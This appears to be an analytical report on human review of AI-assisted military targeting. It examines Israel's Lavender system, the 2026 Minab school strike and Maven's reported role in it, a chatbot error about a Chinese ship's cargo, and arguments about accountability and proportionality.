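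In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's article for the view that reports of a seconds-long review were "likely incorrect". They argue that Israel's use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The article is good evidence that reviews lasting seconds were not the general practice, but it does not show that B. was wrong about his own work. Practice probably varied between units and over time. The point about commanders is stronger, and B.'s account supports it. He described superiors who shouted for more targets and a threshold that fell when there were too few. But this does not rule out very short reviews, since a commander who sets a low threshold can also allow them.

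The New York Times has since provided better evidence about the commanders' rules. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). They found that on the first day of the war Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers much wider authority to strike, and that officers could endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. They also found that the military struck targets with less intelligence than in previous conflicts, according to JTA's summary, *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*. Country News reported that the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

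More recent accounts mostly repeat the original claims about review, and the two discussed here add no new witnesses. In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch, citing +972 Magazine, wrote that "intelligence officers" reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, but that figure seems to come from B. alone. In October 2026, Keating repeated the 10 percent error rate, also from +972 Magazine.

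| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Israel used AI to produce many targets | The military's own announcements about Gospel | Established |
| Commanders loosened the rules after 7 October | More than 100 interviews; the military acknowledges a change | Established, but its lawfulness is disputed |
| Lavender scored people as likely militants | Anonymous sources in two investigations; the 2023 lecture | Well supported, but the military denies it |
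| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | Unconfirmed; the military denies having such a kill list |
| About 10 percent of the names were wrong | Anonymous accounts of an unpublished check | Unconfirmed |
| Some officers checked only that the target was male | Anonymous sources in two investigations | Plausible for some units and periods; the military denies it |
| Review took about 20 seconds | Apparently one anonymous officer | Unconfirmed, and doubtful as a general rule |

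### How many hours a fuller review would take

Reviewing 1,000 nominations takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each and 500 hours at 30 minutes each. The table below also includes the shortest and longest times the Post reported, and applies all four to Lavender's reported peak. The last column assumes that 300 people, the reported staff of the target factory, each spend a full eight-hour day reviewing names.

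| Time per name | 1,000 names | 37,000 names | Time for 300 reviewers to check 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 50 hours | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 18,500 hours | 8 days |
| 5 hours | 5,000 hours | 185,000 hours | 77 days |

Those soldiers also had to vet Gospel's recommendations, so they could not have spent all their time on Lavender. If only 50 of them had been free, spending half an hour on each name would have taken about 46 days. But they could have started with the people the air force was about to attack. They could not have built a full case against each of 37,000 people in a few weeks, but a review much longer than 20 seconds looks feasible.

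### The pace of strikes in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Cooper called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If officers had first seen these targets that day, reviewing each one for half an hour would have taken more than 60 people, each working an eight-hour shift.

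But reviewers had seen many of the targets earlier. General Dan Caine said at a briefing on 2 March that forces had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets" after months, and in some cases years, of planning (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). One person working full-time could review 1,000 targets for half an hour each in about three months. The number of strikes on the first day is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone had reviewed the targets.

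Preparing targets early gives their records time to go out of date, as they reportedly had for the school in Minab that US forces hit that day. Reviewing each target again for five minutes in the last day before the attack would have taken about 83 hours, or ten people working eight hours each. That is a small staff for a campaign of this size, but five minutes would be enough only if the reviewers had current information.

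The pace fell sharply after the first day. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports a Central Command (CENTCOM) count that leaves only about 250 targets for the second day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) puts the total at about 6,000, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts it at more than 13,000 by 6 April. The average was therefore about 430 targets a day from day 3 to day 13 and about 280 a day after that.

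Reviewing 280 targets a day for half an hour each would take about 18 people. The 280 includes only targets that US forces struck, and reviewers also have to spend time on those they reject. Later targets may also have taken more work to review, because fewer were probably in the prewar plans. The Arms Control Association reports that the software could turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes. It also cites a White House count that includes 1,450 industrial targets. A factory can serve both civilians and the military, so half an hour might not be enough to review one.

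The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed these targets or how long they spent. It did release figures on software use, and Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of the Maven Smart System rose 89 percent month to month during the campaign. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that people will always analyse the situation and "drastically reduce the errors". Use could have risen with people doing so, but also with the same number of reviewers approving more of the software's output.

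### Time, the question and the accepted error

Lack of time, the usual explanation for a cursory review, fits B.'s account poorly. He said he handled dozens of names a day, and 50 names at 20 seconds each take only about 17 minutes. If his other duties had left him two hours a day for reviews, he could have spent more than two minutes on each name.

More time would have helped little if B. still only had to check that the target was a man. He could have listened to a voice for ten minutes without learning whether it belonged to a militant or a militant's brother. To catch a case where one had been mistaken for the other, he would have needed to ask who was carrying the phone that day and to have a way to find out.

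The Post describes a similarly narrow check on civilian harm. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts estimated how many people remained in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower. Software showed a green light if a building's estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. A soldier objected that the method missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. A commander could therefore check the light carefully and still not know whether a family was inside.

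The army's tolerance for known errors is a separate problem. One source said that "mistakes were treated statistically", and others said they had essentially been asked to treat Lavender's decisions as orders. Officers who approve a name under such instructions may distrust the software and still be following the rules, so they are not showing automation bias. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued similarly in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. He also warned against jumping to conclusions about systems that nobody independent had examined.

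Two of the officers defended the policy. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable argument for using software to draw up a list, but not for leaving the names on it unchecked. Another source argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so an army has to live with some mistakes. An army does have to accept some errors, but the law still requires it to do everything feasible to verify each target. If commanders know that one name in ten is wrong and the review confirms only that the target is male, they have almost as much reason to doubt that he is a militant as they had before.

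## The Minab school strike: which checks existed and which failed

On the first day of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, including the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about the decision comes from anonymous officials, often at second hand. Their accounts still agree on enough to trace the error from an old database entry to the missile launch.

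### From naval base to school

The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on a site that had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence was built between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the school were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was marked on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. By 2018, commercial images also showed a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

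In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that US forces use to develop targets, so the database continued to list a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits this discovery to the Los Angeles Times, and Erfan credits it to Bloomberg. The Decoder also mentions a reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave to Bloomberg, so the two accounts may describe the same article and don't clearly confirm each other.

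The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Some of the target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab entry was not unusual. Iran's navy was also a low priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the Minab building several times but nobody updated the database.

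### The approval and the strike

The DIA passed Central Command, which ran the war, a record that still labelled the school as a military target. Central Command officers used this record to create the strike coordinates.

According to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The military has not disclosed how many other targets carried such warnings, or what was at those sites when the missiles hit. The error rate therefore can't be estimated from the one known error among more than 1,000 targets.

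Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February 2026, while classes were in session. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN inquiry found that two missiles struck the building a short time apart, and counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, puts the number of missiles at three and reports that after the first hit, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned parents to come and collect them.

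### Why the death tolls differ

The most carefully documented count is by Airwars, which spent months checking names against public sources. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports 157 identified dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168, and the lower figure covers only the people it could name.

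Totals from Iranian officials are mostly higher. In March they spoke of at least 175 deaths, and China's state news agency still gave a figure above 170 in October. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, but *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) breaks that figure into categories that add up to 155. Some of the variation probably comes from careless copying. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites Iranian state media for a total of 168 dead, most of them children, whereas Cohen cites the same media for 168 dead children and 14 dead adults.

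Reports of the UN's death toll for Minab also differ. YAC News gives at least 156. AP reports at least 178 deaths in the two strikes the UN investigators examined, including 22 in the other strike, which also leaves 156 for Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN figure as 157, including 123 children, which matches Airwars' count.

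### An unpublished inquiry and a UN finding

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had reached the same conclusion. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran, which is not known to have Tomahawks.

A general from outside Central Command investigated the strike and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since. Shalev writes that Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility.

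As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military.

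Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported pressure from Congress in July to release the findings. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the midterm elections. Five days later, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the Pentagon would publish the results when the time came, according to Hui (2026), in *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查”* ("Nearly eight months after the Iranian school attack, the US is 'still investigating'"). The elections took place on 3 November, and Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November.

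On 17 September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, and the White House and State Department rejected the report.

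Some lawyers who accept that the strike broke the law of war doubt that it was a war crime. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticises the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning on this point, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" has a narrow legal meaning, and the officers seem to have aimed precisely at one building, believing it was military.

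Just Security argued in March that a war crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed because nobody in the chain of approval appeared to have known that the building was a school. It suggested a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law instead, which does not require proof of intent. The later report about bypassed warnings makes that charge more plausible. But the reported warnings were about old intelligence, so a commander could have read one without learning that children were in the building.

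### Four accounts of AI's part

Officials first described a human error, telling The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame and that this was unlikely. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target lists, saying they had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and had missed public information about the school. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make that error.

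In July, Cohen's sources put much of the responsibility on senior commanders. The main failure they describe was a decision to go ahead despite warnings, which would have been a failure with or without AI.

Bloomberg's September investigation gave software a larger role. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. They said the Maven Smart System had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven, and some Central Command personnel expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. The headline of Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes too far because the review is unpublished and the officials named AI as one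 of several causes.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The officials who spoke in March were mainly explaining how the school got onto the target list, while Bloomberg's sources were explaining why nobody removed it. Maven could easily have recommended a site that had been on Central Command's list for years. The Decoder goes further and says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is hard to reconcile with The New York Times's report that Claude does not directly create targets, or with General Caine's statement that hundreds of the targets were planned long in advance.

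Whether staff would have checked the school more carefully without Maven is still disputed. Bloomberg's sources spoke six months later than the first officials and had been involved in the review, so they probably knew more. But people at Central Command have a motive to blame the software, and Palantir has a motive to blame the data. Palantir's statement could also be entirely true and still describe a serious gap. If Palantir does not think the software is meant to find bad intelligence, and some users think it is, there may be nobody checking for it.

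### Who could have caught the error

| Who | What could have exposed the error | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|
| DIA analysts who maintained the record | The 2019 note; satellite images from 2018 onwards | The note was in an unlinked tool, and Iran's navy was a low priority |
| Intelligence agencies, if asked to vet the target | Current images and public sources | It is unclear whether Central Command asked |
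| Central Command's targeting officers | Newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | They used the DIA's record without updating it |
| Military lawyers | The date when someone last confirmed the building's use | They probably worked from the same outdated classification |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Public maps and listings that showed the school | They never reviewed the site |
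| Staff using Maven | A comparison of the record with newer sources | Some expected the software to flag problems |
| Senior commanders | Warnings that the intelligence was out of date | They reportedly bypassed the warnings for "expediency" |
| Reviewers in the last 24 to 48 hours | A comparison of old and new images | It is unclear whether anyone requested one |
| Whoever controlled the later missiles | Images or reports after the first hit | It is unclear whether anyone looked, or could still have stopped them |

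The most important unknown is whether Central Command asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told reporters that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. If Central Command did skip it, the commander used the discretion that US doctrine allows and went without the most relevant check. If the agencies did vet the site, they cleared a building that had been recognisable as a school for at least eight years, which would suggest that making vetting compulsory may not solve the problem.

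The age of the imagery may explain less of the mistake than it seems to. The Decoder reports that the images were seven years old, so they would date from about 2019. By then commercial satellites had already photographed the playground, and the analyst who wrote the note had seen the change. If the seven-year figure is right, a close look at even these old images might have revealed the school. Reviewers may have only glanced at them with the military label already in mind. Albergotti points out that unless reviewers compared current images with older ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the label.

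According to Just Security, a legal review based on the DIA's outdated classification would not have revealed the mistake either, so the failure was systemic and not an individual lawyer's. That is probably true of legal review as it usually works, but a lawyer could have asked when anyone had last confirmed the building's use. The outdated classification would also have distorted the estimate of civilian harm, because an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility would have expected few civilian deaths.

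Only the civilian-harm specialists start their work with the people near a target rather than its military value. Hegseth's cuts had left fewer than 20 of them across the department, and only one of the ten at Central Command. At half an hour per target, that person would have needed about three months to review 1,000 targets, while the original ten would have needed a little over six days. But Bloomberg also linked the team's absence to decisions about its role, so extra staff would have helped only if commanders had let them see the targets.

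Several of these people could reasonably have believed that someone else had done the checking. The New York Times reports that Central Command's officers are responsible for checking the intelligence they get from the DIA, but sometimes do not in the opening days of a war. Before the Belgrade embassy bombing, military planners likewise assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former director, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

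Most of the reviewers seem to have relied on the same database entry and so shared the same error, but some of them could have discovered it. Commanders who saw a warning that the record was out of date could have asked for a new satellite image without knowing about the school. Minab was a fixed site that planners had had years to look at, so it is difficult to argue that getting a current image was not feasible.

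### Why both sides cite Minab

People who doubt the value of human review can point out that the strike passed through several human checks and none stopped it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff also relied on Maven to catch problems they were supposed to check for themselves, which is automation bias. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which EconoTimes presents as his own assessment. Even if he is right, that is little reassurance, because the person's approval did not prevent the strike.

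Those who blame people more than AI can reply that no public evidence shows the software misread anything. The record was wrong before Maven used it, and people had failed to correct it for years. On this view, the strike supports more automation, because software could have compared the record with far more information than a hurried officer could.

Each side is partly right, because the effect of better AI would have depended on the information it received. Given only the DIA's record, a much more accurate model would still have labelled the site military, and the strike would probably have gone ahead. Just Security warns that software that repeats an old label in this way can give it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

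A model that compared the record with current satellite images and public sources would have had a good chance of catching the error. The school had been online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against services such as Google Maps will flag similar cases for human review, and Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

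Albergotti's claim that AI would probably not have made this mistake is therefore true only of AI set up to search those sources. It also unfairly compares people who did not search the internet with software that would have. An officer who typed the location into a search engine might also have found the school. The software's real advantage is that it could run the same search on 1,000 targets in a day, which would otherwise take a large staff.

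Even a successful search would not have saved the school unless someone had also stopped the strike. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, and warnings about old intelligence reportedly reached commanders in 2026, but neither led anyone to remove the target. An AI system's alert could also have failed to get the target removed, though a specific alert might have had a better chance. A commander in a hurry can more easily dismiss a notice that a file is out of date, which may apply to many targets, than a message that there is a primary school at these coordinates.

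## What human judgement adds besides catching errors

The usual reason for keeping a person in the loop is to catch wrong target nominations, but defenders of human review give others. They argue that people know things the data leave out, that software cannot weigh civilian deaths against military gain, that a person can halt an operation, and that somebody has to answer for a strike. If they are right, even a reviewer who misses most of the software's errors could be worth having.

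### Knowledge that is missing from the data

An officer reviewing the fuel depot may have heard from a colleague that the air force changed suppliers last month, and another may know that tomorrow is a holiday and half the town will be queuing for petrol. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that decision-support systems can search enormous amounts of data for patterns, but their outputs lack the context people need to understand how others behave. She associates common sense and context-dependent judgement with people, and an inability to admit ignorance with machines.

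Background knowledge helps only if the reviewer has it. An officer thousands of miles from the depot may have less information about the town than a language model with access to its local news. In Minab, the missing context was online, where software could have found it too. A reviewer's background beliefs can also be wrong, as the USS Vincennes crew's were.

Working with AI may also make people less inclined to use what they know. Defense One reported a warning that these tools can discourage experienced analysts from following the intuitions they need to spot rare exceptions. It also described Wharton research published in January 2026, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

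Bode makes a related criticism of how armed forces divide work between people and machines. British military planners, for example, want to give machines the tasks that machines do best and leave people the rest. She objects that people's strengths change when a machine takes over part of their job, because the new arrangement creates new weaknesses, such as lapses in vigilance. An officer who was good at spotting oddities in raw intelligence may be much worse at spotting them in a list that software has already ranked.

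### Weighing deaths against military gain

Deciding whether a strike is proportionate requires a value judgement, unlike deciding whether the depot supplies the airfield, which is a question of fact. Suppose two commanders agree that destroying the depot would ground enemy aircraft for two days and would probably kill five people in the houses next door. One approves the strike and the other refuses. Later evidence couldn't show which of them was right, because they disagree about how much two days without air attacks are worth.

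Engineers could train a model to predict what earlier commanders would have decided. It would then reproduce those commanders' tolerance for civilian deaths, and nobody would have considered whether that tolerance suits the present war.

A lawful strike can still be a bad idea. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could strike in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Summers imagines a compound in a crowded district where intelligence has located an enemy commander responsible for scores of deaths. Even a lawful strike there might anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, divide a coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must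 remain human, and to redesign oversight for faster operations instead of abandoning it.

In practice, commanders often do this weighing for many strikes at once, as the Israeli army reportedly did when it set a limit on civilian deaths in Gaza. An officer who compares a strike's estimated deaths with a preset limit is doing arithmetic that software could do just as well. Someone exercised human judgement when choosing the limit, perhaps weeks earlier and without any particular family in mind.

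The weighing also depends on how likely the nomination is to be correct. If there is a 90 percent chance that the depot is military, the commander should count only 90 percent of the advantage of destroying it. At 25 percent, the commander should count only a quarter, although the five neighbours would be in just as much danger. Commanders who have to judge proportionality therefore have their own reason to demand the accuracy figures that Khlaaf wants.

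### A Chinese ship and a false report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

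According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both open sources and classified signals intelligence, and got the cargo wrong. With AI's help again, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports and distributed it.

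The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the analyst did not detect the error and that commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of what each source confirmed. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said that military aircraft were in the air.

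Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot to help produce it and that the chatbot had the cargo wrong, so they called off the boarding and the ship continued its voyage. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that the officials who found the error examined the underlying intelligence, so they did more than reread the finished report. None of these accounts identifies the officials or explains why they did so. They may have been doing a routine final check, which would probably happen again next time. They may equally have acted on one person's hunch, or out of nervousness about boarding a Chinese vessel, in which case a similar error about a less sensitive target could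 easily get through.

CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. Anyone who read the manifest could have seen the mistake if it listed tractor parts, but even a specialist could have struggled if it listed industrial pumps that a uranium plant might also use. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Ornedo (2026) reports in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that a defence official's statement to the Daily Beast neither confirmed nor denied the episode.

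Critics of human review can point to the analyst, who was best placed to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest but passed the error on. The commanders who received the report believed it too, probably in part because its familiar format gave no sign that a chatbot had supplied the main finding. Defenders can point to the officials who stopped the boarding. Without them, armed Americans would probably have boarded a Chinese ship on false grounds, since no software is known to have flagged the error.

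The episode is little evidence of how often people catch such errors. CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before, but calculating a catch rate would require knowing how many there were and how many of them somebody stopped. The episode does support the narrower conclusion that going back to the source material helps. That is how the officials caught the error, and it also helped participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. A third officer who read only the polished report would probably have believed it as well.

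### The power to stop

A person can halt an operation because of a doubt, before knowing exactly what is wrong. An officer watching a depot might see a school bus pull in and hold fire, even if nobody had written a rule about buses. Engineers can give software stopping rules, such as suspending any strike on a site that nobody has confirmed for a year, but they have to think of each rule in advance.

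Stopping an operation takes time, current information and enough authority that others obey. The officials in the Chinese ship case had all three. Intercepting a ship takes long enough for someone to ask questions, and commanders can recall a boarding party. The boarding party would also have seen the cargo before anyone destroyed it, though by then the confrontation with China might have begun. A missile crew has much less chance to reconsider, and a targeting cell that handles hundreds of strikes a day is unlikely to give each one the attention the Chinese ship received.

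Reviewers may lack the authority to stop a strike even when they have enough time to review it. In the Minab case, warnings about old intelligence did not stop the strike. An officer who halts a strike has to justify the delay immediately, but one who lets a bad strike proceed may never hear about it.

People can also intervene and make things worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

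Halting a strike is usually safer than overriding a reactor's pumps. If an officer wrongly spares a fuel depot, it will still be there tomorrow and the force has lost a day, but the crew of a wrongly spared missile launcher may fire within minutes. The power to stop is therefore most valuable for planned strikes on fixed sites, where a mistaken halt does the least harm and there is usually time to look again.

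### The moral crumple zone

Military writers who defend the commander's role emphasise responsibility. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, argued in Global Security Review that machines may help detect targets but "do not inherit command responsibility". He cited the Army's targeting manual, under which commanders give final approval and decide how much risk is acceptable. In his account, analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it, and humans remain responsible for the outcome.

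Fecteau concedes that reviewers may increasingly confirm a model's logic instead of challenging it, and he wants doctrine to give human judgement precedence over AI recommendations. Precedence would not help when a commander agrees with a wrong recommendation. He also cites the Minab strike as evidence that human review is needed, although by his own account people had validated that strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. His argument is more useful for deciding who should answer for a strike than for showing that review makes strikes accurate. One of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

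Elish explains why naming a responsible person can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. She argues that this happened at Three Mile Island. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Yet the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and the control room gave the operators misleading information.

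Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. She objects to treating those actions in isolation, because designers, managers and regulators had shaped the operators' options. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which shows that blame can fall on the nearest person but not how often it does.

The idea fits some people in the targeting process much better than others. An analyst with three minutes, no translator and a risk score from somebody else's software has little control over whether the target is right. A senior commander decides how many targets to strike each day, how many people review them and whether to ask the intelligence agencies to vet targets. Blaming the commander for a predictable failure is far less unfair than blaming the analyst.

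The analyst in the Chinese ship case falls between the two. Nobody has reported that a superior ordered the analyst to trust the chatbot, and the intelligence about the manifest was available for comparison. But CNN reported that the military has no single standard for checking AI-generated information. Blame can also shift easily to the nearest human, as in a small example from The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), where the summary line attributes the misidentification to the analyst but the article itself attributes it to the chatbot.

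*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) recommends judging whether blame is fair by asking what the person's role required, whether that was too much to expect, and whether the role's duties conflicted. An officer ordered to verify every target and also to approve 50 an hour has conflicting duties, and the person who issued both orders bears much of the responsibility for what goes wrong.

Even half a dozen approvals may also leave nobody answerable if each person in the chain can point to the one before. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the review committee held neither the aircrew nor senior leaders criminally responsible, because both had relied on information from someone else.

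### Does good faith excuse a commander?

Suppose a commander approves the strike on the depot because the software recommended it, sincerely believing that the depot is military, but it turns out to have been civilian. In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a chapter on moral responsibility in military teams of people and AI, Devitt (2022) argues that a person is to blame only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene, and were free to decide. Someone who was misinformed is not to blame, unless their own actions kept them from being properly informed.

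That exception does most of the work. Devitt also distinguishes recklessness, in which a person foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it, from negligence, in which a person fails to consider that harm is likely. Applied to the depot, her criteria give different answers depending on what the commander knew and did:

| The commander's position | Probable moral judgement |
|---|---|
| Had seen good test results for the software, and the file showed that someone had confirmed the depot's use last week | Excused, because the commander was misinformed despite taking care |
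| Never asked how often the software is wrong or how old the record was | Negligent, if there was time to ask |
| Read a warning that the records were out of date and went ahead to save time | Reckless, if the commander realised that some sites might now be civilian |
| Had set a pace at which nobody could check the records | To blame, because the commander's own decision caused the ignorance |

Good faith excuses a commander only as far as their trust in the software was reasonable. Commanders have always relied on staff whose work they could not repeat, and relying on well-tested software need not be worse. But a commander can ask an analyst where a claim came from and how sure the analyst is. If the software cannot reliably provide this information, and nobody has measured its error rate on the kind of target in question, the commander has much less reason to trust it.

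These are moral judgements. Criminal guilt is harder to establish, and Devitt notes that the law sets a very high bar for proving that someone deliberately intended to harm civilians. A commander can deserve blame for carelessly approving a strike even if doing so was not a war crime.

The excuse also weakens with experience. The first commander whose software repeats an old database entry may not have expected it. After Minab, a commander who approves a target without asking when anyone last confirmed what it was used for can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. How much the excuse weakens depends on what other commanders are told about the earlier failure.

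### Deterrence when inquiries stay secret

One argument for a named decision-maker is that people who expect to answer for a careless approval have a reason to take care. The strength of that reason depends on how likely they are to be held responsible. Suppose, as an invented example, that one careless approval in 20 leads to a wrong strike, investigators examine one wrong strike in five, and they trace responsibility to the approver in one of every five cases they examine. An officer who approves a target without reading the file then has a 1 in 500 chance of being held responsible, but saves time on every file.

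The Pentagon had still not published the Minab inquiry by late November 2026, so even the most prominent case can remain publicly unresolved for months. Air Force Times reported in March that people were asking whether a human had verified the target and were still waiting for an official explanation.

An unpublished inquiry can still deter people inside the armed forces, because colleagues will hear if a commander loses a post or a promotion. Confidentiality may also encourage witnesses to speak frankly about their own mistakes. But outsiders cannot tell whether any of this has happened, and the armed force decides who sees findings that might embarrass it. Publishing what failed, without names or classified sources, would warn other commanders and preserve much of the benefit of confidentiality.

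Harsher punishment would not necessarily make reviewers more careful. An analyst who fears being ruined by one mistake has a reason to hide a near miss that others could have learned from. Devitt warns that armed forces can put good people in situations where they cannot act well, then punish them to satisfy a demand for accountability. She calls these people "cooked", to distinguish them from the "bad apples" who harm civilians deliberately and the "mad" ones who can no longer make sound decisions.

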